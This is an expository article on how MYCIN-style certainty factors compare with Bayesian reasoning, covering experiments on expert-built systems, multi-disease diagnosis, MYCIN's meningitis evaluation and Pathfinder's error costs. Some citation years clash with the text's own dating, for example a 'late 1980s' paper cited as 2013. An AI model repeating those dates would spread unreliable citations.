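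In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, a paper from the late 1980s, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013) studied the errors people introduce when they build expert systems. Sixty volunteers from the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas learned to tell whether an imaginary machine was malfunctioning from its temperature and pressure. They practised until they were right about 85% of the time, which was close to the best possible. Each then built a small expert system with one of six methods, including EMYCIN, and adjusted it until satisfied.

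A malfunction had a probability of 0.1 if both readings were normal, 0.2 if only one was high and 0.9 if both were high. The ten EMYCIN systems got 90% of their diagnoses right when the readings agreed, but only 31% when one was high and the other normal. PROSPECTOR did about as badly on these mixed readings, with 26%, while the other four methods scored between 53% and 74%.

Vaughan and colleagues traced the failures to the numbers the volunteers had entered. For mixed readings, the strengths in the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems were much too high, so the systems overestimated the chance of a malfunction. The volunteers had not made this error themselves in the practice rounds, where they were no more likely than anyone else to guess "malfunction" when the readings were mixed.

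EMYCIN's arithmetic could have handled the problem. The prior probability of a malfunction was 0.41. A high reading alone raised it to 0.69, and a normal reading lowered it to 0.13. By the 1975 definition, the correct factors are 0.475 for a high reading and -0.683 for a normal one. With those factors, the parallel rule gives the following results.

| Readings | True probability | Parallel rule |
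|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One high, one normal | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Both high | 0.90 | 0.84 |

These answers always lead to the right diagnosis. They are somewhat inaccurate because the two readings are not conditionally independent, but the errors are small compared with those of the volunteers' systems.

The experiment is good evidence that people tend to enter certainty factors that are too high, at least for a problem like this one. The volunteers ranged from newcomers to experienced builders of expert systems, and each worked on a single small problem. MYCIN's experts had years to adjust their rules, but the volunteers also tested and adjusted theirs until they were happy with the results, and their factors were still too high.

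### Twenty difficult patients

In 1993, *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 2013) reported the most realistic test of the parallel rule's assumptions. The test used 20 challenging cases published in the *American Journal of Medicine*. Many of the patients had several diseases at once, and autopsies had established the correct diagnoses. The knowledge base came from QMR, a successor to INTERNIST-1, and covered 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. The QMR group had prepared the cases to test its own system, and Heckerman and Shwe used the first 20 of the 48 they received.

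Heckerman and Shwe compared three models, all of which used the same underlying probabilities:

- Simple Bayes assumed that each patient had exactly one disease.
- The "multimembership Bayes" model considered each disease separately and multiplied the likelihood ratios of the findings. It is mathematically equivalent to MYCIN's parallel rule.
- The noisy-OR model allowed several diseases and let each of them cause a finding independently.

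The multimembership model, which is equivalent to the parallel rule, greatly overestimated the probabilities of diseases, and simple Bayes greatly underestimated them. In the first case, the patient had 51 positive findings and four diseases. The noisy-OR model gave five diseases a probability above 0.5. Of the 50 diseases that noisy-OR ranked highest, the multimembership model gave 43 a probability above 0.5, and simple Bayes gave none.

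Overestimation occurs because each disease's probability is updated separately, even when another disease could explain the same findings. Suppose two diseases each have a prior of 0.01, and each causes a particular finding in 90% of patients with the disease. The finding has a probability of 0.001 in patients with neither disease. Its likelihood ratio is about 90 for either disease, so it raises the probability of each to 0.48. Now suppose the patient has a second finding with the same causes and probabilities. Multiplying the ratios gives each disease a probability of 0.99. But the correct probability is 0.50 for each, because either disease alone can account for both findings and patients rarely have both diseases.

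With dozens of findings and hundreds of diseases, this error repeats many times. Heckerman and Shwe had expected the error's direction but were surprised by its size. Simple Bayes errs in the opposite direction because its probabilities must add up to 1, so four diseases cannot all be probable.

The noisy-OR model agreed best with the autopsies overall, but in three cases it ranked the correct diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th. In some patients with only one disease, simple Bayes was closer. The noisy-OR model also took up to three hours per case on a 1990s desktop computer, while the other two took less than a second.

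This is stronger evidence of overstatement than the reactor experiment because it uses real patients and a very large knowledge base. The multimembership model is a Bayesian calculation with priors and correct likelihood ratios for each finding, so the fault is not unique to certainty factors. The model overstates evidence because it assumes that findings are independent whenever a particular disease is absent. MYCIN had a few hundred rules and covered a far narrower field, so it may not have overstated evidence to the same degree.

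### Why the results point both ways

Later writers have repeated both conclusions without reconciling them. Wright and Hicks (2007), in *A New Uncertainty Calculus For Rule-Based Expert Systems*, list as accepted findings both that certainty factors are too extreme and that they treat data as less diagnostic than it is. The first finding matches the reactor experiment, and the second matches the 1975 comparison, including its figure of 25% for responses in the wrong direction. The two experiments used different formulas for mixed evidence, and one tested a whole set of rules while the other tested the merging of evidence.

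The same formula can also overstate or understate the evidence when given identical inputs. In the example with two diseases, each finding alone raises the probability of a disease from 0.01 to 0.48, so its factor under the 1975 definition is 0.47. The parallel rule combines two such factors into 0.72, which gives a probability of 0.72. If the other disease can also cause both findings, the correct probability is 0.50 and the rule overstates the evidence. If the findings are conditionally independent signs of the first disease alone, with the same likelihood ratios, the correct probability is 0.99 and the rule understates it. The certainty factors are the same in both cases, so one can't tell from the program's numbers which error it is making.

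## Whether the errors change rankings and decisions

A certainty factor can be badly wrong in size and still lead to the right choice. Heckerman gives an example with three equally common diseases and many findings, each of which occurs in 80% of patients with the first disease, 60% with the second and 20% with the third. After 20 such findings, independent given each disease, the correct probability is 0.997 for the first disease and 0.003 for the second. The parallel rule gives nearly 1 for the first and 0.95 for the second. It overstates the second about 300-fold but still ranks the first highest, so a physician who treats the most likely disease would choose the same treatment either way.

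Buchanan and Shortliffe write in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that they justified the assumptions behind certainty factors by how well MYCIN made decisions.

### MYCIN's prescriptions compared with specialists'

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) provides the best evidence for those decisions. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

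Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. The table shows some of the results.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (out of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
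| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, too few to show that it was better, but it clearly performed at their level.

In the three cases where MYCIN's treatment did not get approval from a majority of raters, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while at least half of the raters wanted two drugs. Overstated certainty about the organism might lead to that choice. But the raters may have had other reasons for preferring two drugs, and Yu and colleagues do not report the certainty factors.

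The study tested the whole program, so it provides little evidence about the arithmetic alone. Yu and colleagues credit MYCIN's success to its detailed, up-to-date medical knowledge and its systematic approach, which meant that it always considered rare diseases. They did not test a version with the same knowledge that combined evidence by Bayes' theorem. Their results show that any errors in the certainty factors were not serious enough to spoil the advice in these ten cases.

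### Rounding the rules' certainty factors

In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper used the same ten cases to test how much the exact values of the certainty factors in MYCIN's rules mattered. They rounded the factors to coarser and coarser scales and reran the cases. With five intervals, for example, a positive factor was rounded to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports how many of the ten cases changed.

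| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

The first two rows are a weak test, because MYCIN's factors clustered around 0.2 and 0.8 and both scales include those values. The last row is a much more severe test, because it allows only 0, 0.5 and 1. Rounding to the nearest value turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.8 into 1, so many weak rules have no effect and many strong ones are treated as conclusive. Even so, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment.

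Buchanan and Shortliffe conclude that the rules did not need fine tuning and that the certainty factors could change by about 0.2 without much effect. This addresses the complaint that experts could not supply precise numbers, but not the complaint that MYCIN combined the numbers wrongly, because Clancey and Cooper did not change the combining rule. Rounding also raises some factors and lowers others, so its errors partly cancel, whereas counting one fact several times always shifts the result in the same direction. Clancey and Cooper also compared the rounded program with the original MYCIN, which may have been wrong.

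MYCIN's use of its rules helps explain the result. A single rule often settled a conclusion, so the program needed parallel combination for only a few important questions, such as the identity of an organism. Conditions were also often certain, so multiplying by their factors changed nothing.

Adams suggested in 1976 that MYCIN probably escaped the difficulties he described because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. Small errors grow along a chain. Lowering one rule's certainty factor from 0.8 to 0.75 has little effect by itself, but doing so for four rules in a row reduces the final factor from 0.41 to 0.32. Adams warned that the model could not do as well in many other fields.

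### Treating several organisms at once

MYCIN's treatments changed less often than its lists of organisms. Buchanan and Shortliffe say this is because a single drug often works against many organisms.

MYCIN could also report several organisms instead of one. It sorted them by certainty factor and cut the list at the largest gap. Suppose four organisms have factors of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.20, but the correct factors are 0.65, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.15. The program ranks the first two in the wrong order and overstates the evidence for all four. The largest gap still comes after the third organism, so the physician treats the same three. A program that reported only the top organism would have reported the wrong one.

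Broad treatment can also do harm, though, because extra drugs can be toxic and lead to further infections. In eight of Yu and colleagues' ten cases, the treating physicians had given two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. They never missed a treatable pathogen, but a program that overstated the evidence for every organism could get the same perfect score for coverage. MYCIN did not seem to do this, since Yu and colleagues describe its choice of drugs as relatively selective.

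### Measuring the harm from wrong diagnoses

Pathfinder, the lymph-node program, did have to choose one diagnosis, and Heckerman measured how bad its mistakes would be for patients. For each serious mistake, he asked the expert what chance of immediate, painless death he would accept to avoid it. For each minor one, he asked how much money the expert would pay to avoid it. He expressed both kinds of answer in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

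| Method | Average loss compared with the best diagnosis | Cases matching the best diagnosis (out of 24) | Expert's rating of the probabilities (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 831 micromorts | 17 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood, equivalent to the parallel rule | 831 micromorts | 17 | 7.33 |
| Posteriors entered as certainty factors | 10,587 micromorts | 12 | 0.03 |

The expert thought simple Bayes gave better probabilities than the odds-likelihood method, but the difference did no measurable harm to patients. One reason is that in 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so confusing them would not affect the patient.

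The third method's errors did matter, since using it instead of simple Bayes was equivalent to accepting an additional 1% risk of death. The method counted the priors repeatedly, but Heckerman suspects that it did more damage by ignoring evidence against a disease. A disease that one finding had ruled out kept the score it had built up from the other findings.

### Ranking borrowers

Schocken and Wang (1992), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity of Two Rule Based Belief Languages*, tested certainty factors against Bayesian numbers supplied by the same people, which neither MYCIN's evaluation nor Pathfinder's did. They looked only at rankings, arguing that most expert systems make little use of the absolute size of their numbers.

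Schocken and Wang gave business students the records of 66 companies. Each record stated whether the company had a union, whether it was private or public, whether it sold consumer or industrial products, and whether it had repaid its last loan. The researchers chose the first three attributes because they would seem unrelated to credit, so the students had to learn from the records. They built the data so that one attribute predicted repayment strongly, one moderately and one weakly.

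The students studied the records for six weeks, with cash prizes for the best predictions. They then ranked the eight possible kinds of company by how likely each was to repay. Afterwards they answered two sets of six questions:

- For certainty factors, a typical question was how likely a private company was to repay or default.
- For the Bayesian method, it was how likely a company that had repaid was to be private or public.

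This produced three rankings per student, one from the student directly and one from each method, and Schocken and Wang compared each with the true ranking. They started with 35 students and excluded seven whose own rankings correlated negatively with the true one, leaving 28.

The two methods gave identical rankings for ten of the 28 students. For the 17 who had learned the task best, certainty factors always matched both the true ranking and the student's own at least as well as the Bayesian method did. Neither method had a consistent advantage for the other 11. Across all 28, certainty factors came closer to the true ranking (significant at the 5% level) and to the students' own rankings (significant only at the 10% level).

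Rankings computed from certainty factors even tended to be more accurate than those made by the students who had supplied the factors. One student's own ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking, compared with 0.98 for the ranking from that student's certainty factors and 0.93 for the Bayesian ranking. A formula applies the same judgments to every company, which people often fail to do.

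Schocken and Wang suggest that certainty factors did better because they need half as many judgments. To score one company, the Bayesian method uses three likelihood ratios, each made from two answers. The certainty-factor method uses three answers, so there are fewer chances for a mistake to affect the score. But each method's questionnaire had six questions, and ranking all eight companies used all six answers, so the saving applies only to individual scores.

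Their algebra also shows that Bayes' theorem can share this advantage, because it too can use answers to the first kind of question. If repayment and default are equally common, and a student thinks 80% of private companies and 60% of unionised companies repay, the odds of repayment are 4 and 1.5. Multiplying them gives odds of 6 for a private, unionised company, or a probability of 0.86. If the result comes from asking for fewer judgments, this version of the Bayesian method should do just as well.

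Another possibility is that the students found it more natural to reason from a company's attributes to repayment. Schocken and Wang found in the students' written reports that 12 mostly reasoned this way and 11 mostly reasoned from repayment to attributes. The Bayesian method did no better even among those 11, though the group was too small to settle this. Heckerman's argument that experts prefer to judge effects from causes may not apply here, because having a union is not an obvious cause or effect of repaying a loan.

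The conditions were also unusually favourable to both methods. The attributes satisfied the independence assumption required for multiplying likelihood ratios, and there were no chains of rules. About half of the companies had repaid, so a certainty-factor scale with its neutral point at 50% was much less likely to misclassify evidence. If 90% had repaid, an answer of 80% would be evidence against repayment but would still count as support on that scale.

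### When the size of the number matters

A system can rank cases correctly and still classify some of them wrongly. In the experiment by Vaughan and colleagues, volunteers built systems that had to call each machine faulty or sound. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the EMYCIN systems' average strengths for the two kinds of mixed readings were 0.81 and 0.59, compared with 0.43 and 0.40 in the systems that used the independence model. The true probability of a fault was 0.2. The EMYCIN strengths could still rank the mixed cases correctly, below machines with two high readings and above those with none, while wrongly classifying them as faulty.

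For the first of the difficult patients studied by Heckerman and Shwe, a hospital that tested for every disease with a probability above 0.5 would run at least 43 tests under the model equivalent to the parallel rule, but only five under the noisy-OR model.

MYCIN's team argued about the program's 0.2 threshold in 1976, in messages that *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints. Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules and gave some of them factors as low as 0.05, expecting several small clues to add up to more than 0.2. Clancey had found that changing a factor by 0.2 made no difference as long as it stayed above the threshold, but he objected that below it, small changes would decide which rules applied. For example, four rules of 0.05 combine to 0.185, which MYCIN ignored, but four rules of 0.06 combine to 0.219, which it accepted. Yu agreed that the meningitis rules were sensitive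 to their factors. If the rules still contained such small numbers in 1979, however, the rounding experiment suggests the danger was limited, since rounding to ten intervals changed only one list of organisms and no treatments.

A threshold can also determine which questions a program asks. Jerry Wallis used certainty factors to stop a program from following weak lines of reasoning. If three rules in a chain have factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, the most they can contribute is 0.196. This is below the threshold of 0.2, so the program does not ask the question at the start of the chain. If the first factor were 0.41, the limit would be 0.201 and the program would ask. An error in a factor can therefore keep evidence out of the calculation.

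Weighing costs against benefits requires actual probabilities. Suppose a treatment brings a benefit *B* to a patient who has the disease and does harm *H* to one who does not. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 - p) × H

or, rearranged, when p is greater than H / (H + B). A safe drug might have a harm of 1 and a benefit of 9, so it is worth giving at any probability above 0.1. An operation with a harm of 3 and a benefit of 2 is worthwhile only above 0.6. In the earlier example of two diseases that could explain the same findings, the parallel rule gave 0.72 when the correct probability was 0.50. That error makes no difference to the decision about the drug, but it leads to an operation that the patient should not have.

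Many of MYCIN's certainty factors, such as those for *Pseudomonas*, already included costs and benefits. They were therefore poorly suited to a calculation that weighs the organism's danger when choosing a treatment, because it would count that danger twice.

Accounting for the harm of a wrong diagnosis does not always change the choice. Heckerman also had Pathfinder choose the diagnosis with the lowest expected harm instead of the most probable one, using simple Bayes for the probabilities. This lowered expected harm by an average of only 20 micromorts per patient, or about $200 at the price the expert put on small risks of death. Heckerman cautions against assuming that the difference would be as small in other fields.

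Even a program that only ranks hypotheses can get the order wrong when their priors differ, as Adams showed with an example of two hypotheses. With three or more mutually exclusive hypotheses, certainty factors can give the wrong order even when the priors are equal. Suppose organisms A, B and C are equally common, and two findings are independent given each organism. The certainty factors below are correctly rescaled likelihood ratios, combined by the parallel rule.

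| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the first finding | 60% | 90% | 5% |
| Patients with the second finding | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| Correct probability after both findings | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Combined certainty factor | 0.18 | 0.23 | -0.87 |

A is the most probable organism, but B has the highest certainty factor. A's factor is also below MYCIN's threshold of 0.2, so MYCIN would treat A as absent in any rule that had A as a condition.
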